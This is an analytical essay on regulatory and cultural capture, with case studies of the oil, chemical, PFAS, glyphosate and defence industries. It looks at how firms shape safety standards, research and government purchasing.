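An explosion at BP's Macondo well on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The presidential commission that investigated mainly blamed poor risk management by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. But *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's report, also criticised how industry and government made safety rules.

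The commission concluded that API could not be relied on to write drilling safety standards while it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. One industry representative told it that API's proposals had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every operator could already meet. Federal rules based on those standards were also weak, including on two procedures that mattered at Macondo. They contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well and none for the negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil and gas can leak in.

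The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This suggests that regulation or working culture made a difference, though it can't show how much of the gap came from API's resistance to a mandatory management system.

In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, written for API, Van Ryan (2011) quoted the institute's Erik Milito, who complained that the commission had examined one accident and used it to question the whole industry. The complaint isn't quite fair, because *Changing Business as Usual* also lists 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when operators in the Gulf lost control of a well.

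Many commentators went further and said the industry had captured MMS. Carpenter and Moss quote a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who called the agency a "rubber stamp" for BP. Some of the evidence is embarrassing. Eilperin and Higham reported in *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure* that, two weeks after the blowout, MMS completed a rule on controlling undersea pressure that used API's wording. The rule had received two favourable comments, one from an industry committee and the other from BP.

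In *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Carrigan (2014) criticises most observers for asking why the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service (MMS) before asking how far it had. Wallach, reviewing the book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, summarises Carrigan's explanation that the agency put energy production first because the public and its elected representatives wanted it to.

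Much of the evidence comes from Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. From 1982 to 1995, Minerals Management Service staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009 they testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land. Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases in 1995, and George W. Bush and Barack Obama both moved to open more of the seabed to drilling. In 1990, nearly four times as many people told Gallup they would put the environment before economic growth as said they would put growth first. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points.

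He also thinks critics misread the agency's best-known scandal. In 2008 investigators reported that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The staff worked in a unit of about 50 people that collected royalties in the form of oil and gas. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his point that the revenue staff were based in Colorado, while the regulators worked mostly near the Gulf. This defence is incomplete, because Carpenter and Moss also cite press coverage from May 2010 of fraternising and drug use at an MMS office in Louisiana.

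Carrigan's evidence makes it hard to argue that MMS defied its political masters by favouring production, but it is weaker evidence against capture in the case of the safety-management rule. The agency wanted a stricter policy, API openly opposed it, and 19 years passed between the first attempt and a binding rule. This looks like corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, and the industry's intent is unusually well documented. It is unproven, though, that API's opposition caused the delay, since an agency that Congress rarely asked about safety might have let the matter drift anyway. Oil lobbying may partly explain Congress's lack of interest, and Carpenter and Moss's definition covers capture of the law as well as of an agency. To clear the industry, Carrigan would need to show where the enthusiasm for drilling came from, as well as how widely people shared it.

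Breaking up MMS was the most visible reform, but Carrigan found that it did little to change how the leasing, safety and royalty staff worked together. If he is right, the department's 2026 decision to reunite leasing and safety may also matter less than either side expects.

API came out of the crisis with more influence. The commission had urged the industry to create a safety body separate from API. Instead, API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in March 2011. Operators must have outside auditors check their management systems, and in 2015 the government made the centre the only body that could accredit those auditors. Delimatsis and colleagues point out that the regulations gave the government no enforcement tools against the centre, and that by March 2021 it had only 18 members in an industry with about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors.

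Its work has had some value, as government reviewers found that audits became more consistent, which let them examine the results in more depth. But the audits still tended to follow a checklist, and half the deficiencies in the third round involved companies that had written procedures but not carried them out properly. API had warned in the 2000s that a plan on paper would not ensure safety. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations Requires Collective* (2016) repeated the call for an independent safety body with no advocacy role.

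### Responsible Care

Chemical makers tried to regulate themselves differently, through a code that their association imposed on every member. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that they appear only in industries that the public or government regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless firm harmed careful firms too.

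In October 1989 the association, by then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run programmes, such as one for continuing reduction of waste, but let each company choose its own targets. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

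King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Pounds of pollution are a poor measure, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox divided each plant's emissions of a chemical by the amount that would oblige a company to report an accidental spill, then added up the results:

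toxicity-weighted emissions = Σ (pounds emitted ÷ reportable quantity in pounds)

A pound of arsenic, which has a threshold of one pound, therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would be expected to emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large pesticide plant, for example, with others like it.

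Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by roughly 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than two. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so an association could truthfully advertise great progress under the programme even though non-members were improving faster.

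The evidence that membership made firms worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study did not measure accidents or worker safety. It is safer to conclude that the programme brought no detectable extra reduction in toxic emissions.

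The association had invited the public to "track us", so campaigners at the Public Interest Research Groups ran a cruder test, described in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998). They called 187 members' plants with seven basic questions, and at 39% of the plants they could not reach anyone to answer them. The result is weak evidence about pollution, but openness was one of the programme's promises.

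The association replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Later statistical research, which accounted for the kinds of firm that choose to join, again found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised the toxicity of their air pollution, relative to output, by 7 to 9% compared with non-members' plants. Those results concern self-regulation without outside certification, so they don't show whether the reforms worked.

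The nuclear industry's experience suggests that the missing element was the threat of government action. Its self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants, and King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also supervised fewer companies, which competed less with one another, so the threat of government action may not explain all of its success.

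### What membership gives a single firm

Membership in a trade association gives a company a share of the group's greater influence. It also leaves the company less exposed to criticism, because the association can oppose a popular safety rule in its own name. BP's comment on the 2010 pressure rule shows the risk of commenting alone. The government's published explanation named BP as a supporter, and it appeared while BP's well was pouring oil into the Gulf.

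King and Lenox describe a shared code as a form of insurance, since a company can point to it after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. They also warn of a "smoke screen", in which good and bad performers look alike to outsiders. This may be one reason dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care.

A record that officials already know is the advantage that takes longest to build. A newcomer can join an old association or help to start a new one, as several AI companies did in 2023 with the Frontier Model Forum, but it can't quickly acquire decades of shared committee work. When the government needed an offshore safety rule in 2010, the American Petroleum Institute had been writing oilfield standards for 86 years, and Minerals Management Service staff had helped to write the one that became law.

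## How industries gain standing in universities and journals

Officials know that the American Petroleum Institute represents the oil and gas industry, and can discount its claims. They are less likely to discount a professor or a paper in a scientific journal, because they assume that neither has a stake in the answer. Legitimacy is the general belief that an organisation and what it does are proper and make sense. A firm gains academic legitimacy when a university, a journal or an apparently independent expert stands behind its claims. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) argues that oil companies that sponsor universities gain some of the public's trust in those universities.

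Firms gain this standing by several means, which give them different amounts of control over the result.

| Means | What the firm does | How it can reach a regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Funding a research centre | Gives money to a university group that chooses its own topics | The centre's staff publish policy reports and testify to legislators |
| Commissioning a study | Pays for an answer to a question of its choice | Lawyers and lobbyists cite the study in court or in comments on a rule |
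| Ghostwriting | Drafts a paper that outside experts sign | Agency scientists count the paper as independent evidence |
| Choosing which results appear | Releases some findings and keeps others | The agency judges the risk without the missing findings |
| Paying a think tank | Supports an institute that writes about policy | The institute's staff advise officials and sit on official commissions |

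A firm can do most of these things honestly, but it can also use any of them for information capture.

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975), a summary by a BP scientist, dated the first suspicion that the gas causes cancer to 1970. Researchers had been trying to reproduce in animals a bone disease seen in heavily exposed workers, and found signs of cancer instead. Cesare Maltoni, an Italian scientist, and others then showed that rodents could develop tumours after long exposure to as little as 50 parts per million, when the legal limit in American workplaces was 500.

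*Deceit and Denial* (2002), by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, describes what the manufacturers did with this knowledge. European companies paid for Maltoni's work. In 1972 the American makers' trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, agreed to keep his results confidential in return for seeing them. By Markowitz and Rosner's account, the association's representatives met federal workplace-health researchers in 1973 without revealing that animals had developed cancer at levels below the legal limit. The secret lasted until January 1974, when the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer. Later that year the government set a new limit of 1 part per million.

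Markowitz and Rosner obtained their documents through their work on litigation, according to *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement*. That involvement is a reason to check their interpretation of the documents, and checking is easier because they have put the documents online.

A later dispute over vinyl chloride concerned how EPA interpreted evidence it already had. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, criticised the agency's 2000 review of the chemical, which they said it had drafted with substantial industry input. The review played down cancers outside the liver and cut the estimate of the chemical's potency tenfold. A potency estimate affects how much pollution the agency will tolerate, because in the simplest case

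acceptable exposure = acceptable risk ÷ potency

Suppose an agency will accept one extra cancer per 100,000 people, and each unit of exposure to a chemical causes one per 10,000. The agency can allow 0.1 units. If it decides the chemical is a tenth as potent, it can allow a whole unit, and cleaning up a polluted site becomes much cheaper.

In *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, Price (2005) replied for the American Chemistry Council that the critics, two of whom worked for advocacy groups, had neglected seven recent studies that supported the agency. Sass and colleagues answered that they had documented the industry's requests and the agency's agreement to them. This shows that the industry got what it wanted, but to show capture, they would also need to establish that the newer studies did not justify the change.

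### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

DuPont and 3M were the main American makers of PFAS, the long-lasting compounds used in Teflon and Scotchgard. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, read all 39 documents in an archive of the two companies' papers from 1961 to 2006. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, had obtained the documents through litigation. The researchers checked each one for six strategies known from tobacco and other industries, such as suppressing unfavourable research. They also searched a medical database to see when outside scientists had learned the facts in the documents.

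In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that chemicals used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses. By 1970 the company knew that one PFAS, which it called C8, was "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1978 its doctor found that an unusually large share of exposed workers had raised liver enzymes. DuPont sent the tests to two laboratories, adopted the more permissive of their two definitions of "normal", and reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

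A survey of exposed workers found that two of eight babies were born with eye or facial defects. Eight births are too few to establish a cause, but a 1981 study also linked C8 to eye changes in rat fetuses. DuPont moved women out of the exposed jobs and told employees it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects. Scientists did not publicly establish that C8 harmed people until 2011.

American law requires chemical companies to tell EPA about substantial risks, since the agency cannot evaluate studies it hasn't seen. In 2004 EPA pursued DuPont for failing to do so. The company settled for a $10.25 million civil penalty, then the largest of its kind, and $6.2 million in environmental projects. The total was less than 2% of the $1 billion a year that DuPont was earning from products that depended on C8. Local officials knew no more than EPA did. When a West Virginia water utility disclosed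 in 2000 that its drinking water contained C8, it repeated DuPont's assurance that the company's own exposure guidelines protected human health.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the two companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on spreading doubt. They found no evidence in the archive of a strategy of funding favourable research, although 3M did pay for a reassuring study of its workers in 1996. But 39 documents from one lawyer's cases are not enough to rule out such a strategy. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* quotes industry papers that describe a plan to "command the science" on PFAS. The companies were also not completely silent. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a paper that reported elevated levels of these chemicals in workers' blood but concluded that they had caused no ill effects.

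### The glyphosate review

Ghostwriting adds papers to the published record. Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced in 1974. *Safety evaluation and risk assessment of the herbicide Roundup* (Williams, Kroes and Munro, 2000), a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, found no risk to people at typical exposures. It became one of the most-cited papers on glyphosate, according to ScienceAlert's *Retracted*.

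In February 2015 a Monsanto employee suggested that the company save money on a new review by writing parts of it. Outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", the employee wrote in an email quoted in California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe*. The employee added that the company had handled a 2000 paper on glyphosate's safety the same way. The ghostwriting became public through a court case in 2017, but the journal did not retract the 2000 paper until late 2025.

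The editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, cited "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence and accountability, as quoted in The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). The retraction notice, reproduced in part by Nestle (2026), adds that Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to the authors and that nobody can tell which passages its employees wrote. The editor also found that the review based its conclusions on cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies available at the time, according to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

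Agencies that assess a pesticide normally receive the manufacturer's own studies and know where they came from. But if the manufacturer also writes a review that three outside scientists sign, the agency may mistake the company's view for an independent assessment of those studies.

The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The retracted paper's abstract says that several regulatory agencies had already found no cause for concern, and Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, still maintains that Roundup is safe when used as directed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked the journal to reverse its decision, and more than 30 scientists joined them. They have a point if the only complaint is about who wrote the review, since a sound study remains sound whoever summarises it. But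 leaving out relevant studies is a defect in a review even if its named authors wrote every word.

### Exxon's projections and its advertisements

Exxon's climate research is evidence against the idea that industry money makes research false. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested every known forecast of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 projections. Company scientists produced 12 of these, mostly with academic co-authors, and took the rest from outside work.

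The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the predicted and observed trends was within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, met this test. Some may have failed only because they were based on wrong assumptions about future carbon dioxide emissions, and when the researchers corrected for this, 12 passed. When they counted each graph or table once, regardless of how many emissions scenarios it covered, up to 83% passed.

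A vague forecast passes this test more easily than a precise one, so the researchers also calculated a skill score. It compares the forecast's typical error with the error of simply assuming that temperatures would stay the same:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change)

If a forecast is typically wrong by 0.1°C and assuming no change is typically wrong by 0.4°C, the forecast's skill is 75%. The company's own models averaged 72 to 75%, depending on the method. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66% on the simpler measure. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government forecasts.

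The public heard something different. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents, including 36 paid advertisements that ran in the *New York Times* in the style of editorials. They coded whether each document accepted that climate change is real and caused by humans. To be fair to the company, they did not count doubt about warming against it in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubt about human causes in those from 1995 or earlier. One author coded every document, and both independently coded a sample of 36 documents, agreeing on the overall position in 89% of cases.

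Among documents that took a position, 83% of the scientific papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt.

Exxon and Mobil did not merge until 1999. The earlier advertisements were Mobil's, while most of the early research was Exxon's, so some of the gap is between two separate companies. This does not explain later statements. In 2000, the merged company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science did not yet allow reasonable predictions about the climate, although company researchers had published such predictions in 1994 and 1997.

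ExxonMobil responds that it researched climate change openly and never suppressed the work. Its publications support that claim, and Supran and Oreskes credit its scientists with advancing the field. Unlike DuPont, Exxon published much of its research, so any regulator could read it. The company was selective later, in what it told newspaper readers, who included legislators and officials.

Anyone who had dismissed the company's climate models in 1985 because an oil company paid for them would have missed good forecasts. Likewise, the expert input that Supran and Oreskes have both given to some lawsuits against oil companies is not enough reason to dismiss their work. Funding is a reason to examine a study's methods more closely and ask what is missing. Comparing many studies by funding source can also reveal a pattern. Hiltner and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that research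 sponsored by drug companies favoured the sponsor's product more often than other research did, though any one of the sponsored studies might be right.

### Oil money in universities

Sponsors have more influence over a study when they choose the question. In the 1990s, while Exxon was appealing a $5 billion punitive damages award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards were inappropriate. Hiltner and colleagues report research by the legal scholar Shireen Barday, who found that Exxon was the most common funder, apart from universities, of law review articles on punitive damages. Courts at all levels cited the Exxon-funded articles, and Exxon's lawyers cited them without mentioning the funding.

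In Canada, the coal company TransAlta helped assign, review and publicise a public health professor's research, according to emails released under freedom of information law. The professor reported that coal plants did not harm local residents' health. The company then used the work, which had not been peer reviewed, to lobby the Alberta government against phasing out coal.

A gift to a research centre gives the donor less control, so its effects are harder to detect. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, looked for such effects in reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, using a program called VADER to score how positive or negative 1,168,194 sentences were. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about some renewable sources, and as positively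 as the gas industry's associations did. At centres that depended less on such funding, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, criticised nearly every step of the study. Both are at Columbia University, where Bordoff heads a centre that the study classed as fossil-funded. They pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas, so it would rate "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as very positive. When they asked ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in 1,556 of their centre's sentences, the share rated positive fell from 68% to 24%. About a third of the "sentences" were fragments such as page headers and references. They also complained that the study gave little attention to its results on oil, which less fossil-funded centres described more favourably.

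This seriously weakens the measure, but it doesn't settle the comparison between centres. Random mistakes by VADER would tend to hide a difference between centres rather than create one. For mistakes to explain the result, they would have to favour gas more at the fossil-funded centres. That is possible, because a centre that studies gas markets and pipelines will use different language from one that studies climate policy. But Bordoff and Heal re-scored only their own centre's sentences, so it is unclear from their figures whether the gap would remain with a better tool.

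Even a reliable gap would not show that money changed anyone's views, since gas companies may prefer to fund centres that already favour gas. Bordoff and Heal note in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* that Almond et al. acknowledge they have no causal evidence. The study also found, without relying on the scoring, that only 23% of reports from the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres between 2009 and 2020 disclosed their funders. Such reports seldom go through a journal's peer review, yet a US Senate committee heard testimony on one of them, a 2011 MIT study funded by the fossil-fuel industry.

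The scale of the funding is also uncertain. Hiltner and colleagues cite a count of at least $770 million in gifts from six fossil-fuel companies and their allies to American universities between 2010 and 2020. The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities* found that 26 of Australia's 37 public universities took money from the industry. But a Columbia University committee (2026) that examined the university's accounts by hand found that fossil-fuel companies provided only 0.1% of sponsored research funding and about 3% of gifts for research and other academic activities. The money was unevenly spread, so it could still matter a great deal to a single centre.

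Scholars have paid little attention to this. In December 2023 Hiltner and colleagues searched a large database for papers whose abstracts mentioned bias or conflicts of interest together with funding or sponsorship. Of the roughly 14,000 they found, only seven mentioned fossil fuels, and most of those were irrelevant. Searches for tobacco, drugs or food each returned hundreds. Secrecy is one reason. A University of Regina professor who co-wrote the paper spent more than three years and went to court to learn who funded fossil-fuel and climate research at her own university.

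An established industry can fund universities for decades with little academic scrutiny, which gives the defenders of newer firms some support. Age may not be the reason, though, since tobacco and drug companies are also old and have faced scrutiny. The Columbia committee faced a version of the double-standard argument when it observed that singling out one industry as unfit to fund research raises awkward questions about others, including weapons manufacturers and technology companies, some of which now fund academic work on AI.

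### Weapons makers and think tanks

Defence companies also gain standing through think tanks, research institutes that write for policymakers and journalists. The best figures come from the Quincy Institute, which compiles donations from annual reports and published donor lists. Quincy is itself a think tank that favours military restraint, so it has a side in this argument. In 2024 Pentagon contractors gave at least $7 million to the 75 leading American foreign policy think tanks, and foreign governments gave more than $25 million, according to Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). Both totals are probably too low because about 40% of the institutes name no donors. *Think Tank Funding Tracker* notes that the law does not require them to. An earlier Quincy count, covered in Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025),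 found that contractors gave 50 institutes $34.7 million between 2019 and 2023, or about $7 million a year.

These sums are small for the donors. The five largest contractors received an average of about $154 billion a year in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024, so $7 million is roughly $45 for every $1 million in contracts.

The Pentagon also pays for research. Responsible Statecraft (2020), the Quincy Institute's magazine, put government and contractor funding for the top 50 think tanks at more than $1 billion over several years. Most of it went to the RAND Corporation, which does contract research for the government. A government paying for research it commissioned raises different concerns from a missile maker funding an institute that recommends missiles, so combining the two overstates the industry's share.

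Think tank staff can influence government decisions directly. Congress created a commission on national defence strategy as an independent body, and in 2024 the commission called for a 5% increase in the Pentagon's $886 billion budget. Some of its members had ties to think tanks that defence contractors fund, according to the Quincy Institute's *Who's Funding DC's Pro-War Think Tanks?* (2025). The Hudson Institute did much of the work on the navy's 2020 plan for a larger fleet, which the defence secretary presented at another think tank. Think tank experts who testify to Congress do not usually mention their institute's donors, so legislators may not know to ask about them.

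Journalists rely on these institutes too. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that 85% of think tank citations in press articles on American military involvement in Ukraine went to institutes with defence industry funding. This figure needs to be compared with the share of well-known institutes that take such money. If that share is four-fifths, a reporter who picked among them at random would produce almost the same result.

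The Quincy Institute also suggests that funding might explain why so many think tanks supported the 2026 war against Iran. It might, but contractors also have good reason to fund institutes that already favour a strong military. A better test would compare the same institutes before and after they gained or lost a donor, but this is difficult because so many do not disclose their donors.

### What separates useful industry research from misuse

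The case for industry research is strong. Companies employ the people who best understand their products, and they hold records of exposed workers and failed equipment that outsiders cannot easily get. It also seems fair for a company that will profit from a chemical to pay for testing it. The Columbia committee adds that in many fields researchers cannot choose their own questions without money, so limits on who may fund them can restrict academic freedom. Its members met as the US government was making large cuts to research funding, which made losing any sponsor more damaging.

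DuPont's funding of research on C8, a PFAS chemical, is an example of company money well used. As part of a legal settlement, DuPont paid for a panel of scientists to study whether C8 had harmed people near its West Virginia plant. The two sides agreed on the panel's three members, and the company had no control over their conclusions. The panel linked C8 to illnesses including kidney and testicular cancer. More than 3,500 people later received a total of $670.7 million for injuries.

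The panel's freedom to decide what to publish protected that work. Many university contracts give researchers less freedom. Hiltner and colleagues describe some that restricted publication or gave donors a majority on a centre's governing board. Louisiana State University allowed oil companies that had given it money to review academic studies, according to DeSmog's *How Oil And Gas Companies Infiltrate Higher Education to Maintain Influence* (2024). A sponsor's review for factual errors is harmless if the researchers can ignore it, but a right to stop publication lets the sponsor hide unfavourable findings.

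Almond and colleagues want universities to disclose the amount, dates and any conditions of each fossil-fuel gift that supports policy research. An honest list of authors and payments would have warned the glyphosate review's readers. Disclosing funding would have done little about PFAS, because the most damaging studies were never published. Regulators can learn of such results only if companies must hand them over and face a penalty for withholding them that exceeds what they gain from secrecy.

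## How firms and government come to share staff, advice and goals

Firms that sell to the government or need its approval also influence officials directly, because their employees routinely deal with those officials. Over the years the two sides may reach policy alignment, meaning that they come to want the same things without anyone acting improperly. Suppose a colonel runs a missile programme, and the colonel's next promotion depends on the missile working and staying in the budget. The manufacturer's profits and several thousand jobs in one legislator's district depend on the same things. The colonel, the manufacturer and the legislator will all argue for the missile, probably sincerely.

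Shared goals can serve the public, as when the navy and its shipbuilders both want safe submarines. They amount to cultural capture only if firms worked to win officials over to their view and the public was worse off as a result. The problem with the missile is that nobody involved has much reason to ask whether the country needs it.

### Eisenhower and the iron triangle

President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, gave the best-known warning about this in his *Farewell Address* (1961). He urged Americans to guard against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of what he called the military-industrial complex. Unsought influence is close to what policy alignment means.

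Eisenhower did not want to dismantle the arms industry. In a passage that Apple (2026) quotes in *Eisenhower's Warning*, he said that the country could no longer wait for civilian manufacturers to switch to making weapons. He also said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, which was an exaggeration. The industry's size and permanence were new, but private yards had built warships for decades, and munitions makers had helped to start their own association in 1919.

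In *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, Adams (1981) studied eight large contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop, and described an "iron triangle" of contractors, Congress and the Pentagon. Congress wants jobs and campaign money, the armed services want their programmes funded, and contractors want orders, so each can help the other two. The ties he examined include Washington offices, campaign contributions, the hiring of officials and seats on federal advisory committees.

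Much of the information shared through these ties is useful. A contractor's Washington staff can tell purchasing officers what troops in the field need, and can warn a service when a congressional committee is about to question its budget. But the warning also helps the service and the contractor defend a programme against the legislators who are supposed to check it.

The government can still discipline its suppliers when it wants to. In November 2026 the White House ordered contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*. An industry that fully controlled its customer would probably not have accepted such terms, though the order could also leave Congress knowing less about the programmes it pays for.

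### Subcontracts in many districts

A contractor can widen its support in Congress by spreading subcontracts across many states. Rockwell International, another of the firms Adams studied, had suppliers for its B-1 bomber in 48 states. President Carter cancelled production in 1977, but Congress kept funding research and test flights, and President Reagan revived the aircraft in 1981.

The subcontracts may not have saved the bomber. A bomber needs thousands of specialised parts, and the firms that make them were already scattered across the country. Reagan had also campaigned on a military build-up. Political scientists who studied congressional votes on weapons during the Cold War mostly found that a legislator's general views on defence predicted the vote better than local contracts did.

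Local jobs probably matter more when the argument is about a single factory. In 2012 the army wanted to stop upgrading its Abrams tanks for a few years because it had enough modern ones. Congress funded the upgrades anyway, which kept a General Dynamics production line in Lima, Ohio, running. Legislators argued that closing the line would lose skilled workers whom the army would need later. This was a reasonable argument, but anyone who wanted to protect the jobs would also have made it. Congress and the contractor were both opposing the agency that used the tanks.

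### Dependence on single suppliers

It is harder for a government to avoid sharing a firm's goals when it has no other supplier. Only one American shipyard, at Newport News in Virginia, builds the navy's aircraft carriers. If it went bankrupt, the navy would have no new carriers, so naval officers have to care about the yard's finances almost as much as its shareholders do.

The Pentagon helped create this dependence. After the Cold War, it told industry leaders that its shrinking budget could not support them all and encouraged them to merge. Its 2022 review of competition found that the number of main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s.

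Northrop Grumman was the only bidder for the contract to develop the Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, after Boeing withdrew in 2019. By July 2024 the programme's estimated cost had risen by 81%, to about $141 billion. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a major programme exceeds its budget, and must then cancel, restructure or recertify it. It recertified the Sentinel as essential. Officials may have been right, since several administrations had wanted a new missile, but they had no rival product to compare it with and could not credibly threaten to switch suppliers.

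The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) considers the act poorly enforced. POGO (2026) reported that the defence bill the House of Representatives passed in July would make two of the three changes to the act it had requested, while the Senate committee's version would not change the act.

Contract spending is heavily concentrated at the top of the market. The five largest contractors received $771 billion from 2020 to 2024, of which Lockheed Martin received $313 billion and RTX, in second place, $145 billion, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The Pentagon spent $4 trillion over 5 years*. The five firms' combined share of contract spending, about 32%, isn't clearly higher than before, since in 2021 Hartung put it at between a quarter and a third in the preceding years.

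### Officials who go to work for contractors

The Government Accountability Office found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former Pentagon officials in 2019. By GAO's definition, only 102 of them were senior, including 75 generals and admirals. The other 1,616 had worked in acquisition, many in middle ranks. The 1,718 figure is widely cited and often misdescribed. Responsible Statecraft, for instance, called the whole group senior government officials. The acquisition officials may still matter a great deal, because a middle-ranking contracting officer can know more about a particular weapon's price than any general.

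The officials were concentrated at firms that develop weapons.

| | Weapons developers | Suppliers of mainly commercial goods and services |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contractors | 9 | 5 |
| Former senior and acquisition officials, 2019 | 1,649 | 69 |
| Pentagon contracts, fiscal 2019 | $47.4 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Former officials per $1 billion in contracts | 35 | 6 |

Raytheon employed the most former Pentagon staff, with 315. McKesson, a drug distributor, had $2.7 billion in contracts and employed at most ten. This may be because a missile maker needs people who understand military requirements and a drug distributor doesn't. Connections may also be worth more in a market with one buyer, few sellers and no list price. GAO's count fits both explanations. The agency noted that the Pentagon also benefits, because it can communicate more easily with contractors who employ its former staff.

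GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over about a decade. One involved a retired air force captain who received probation for trying to win government business for his new employer after ethics officials had told him in writing that it was illegal. The low number is weak evidence of good behaviour because the Pentagon's inspector general does not track such violations. Ten contractors gave GAO lists naming 816 former officials who might be subject to restrictions, but GAO found 1,149 at the same firms by matching military and tax records, and it is hard for firms to police former officials they don't know they employ.

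It is difficult to say whether movement through the revolving door has grown. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) counted about 6,600 former personnel with security clearances at contractors in the mid-1980s, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a later GAO count of 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006. These counts covered different groups of people and different numbers of firms, so they do not show a trend. At least nine people in the 2006 data could have been working for a contractor on the same contracts they had overseen for the government.

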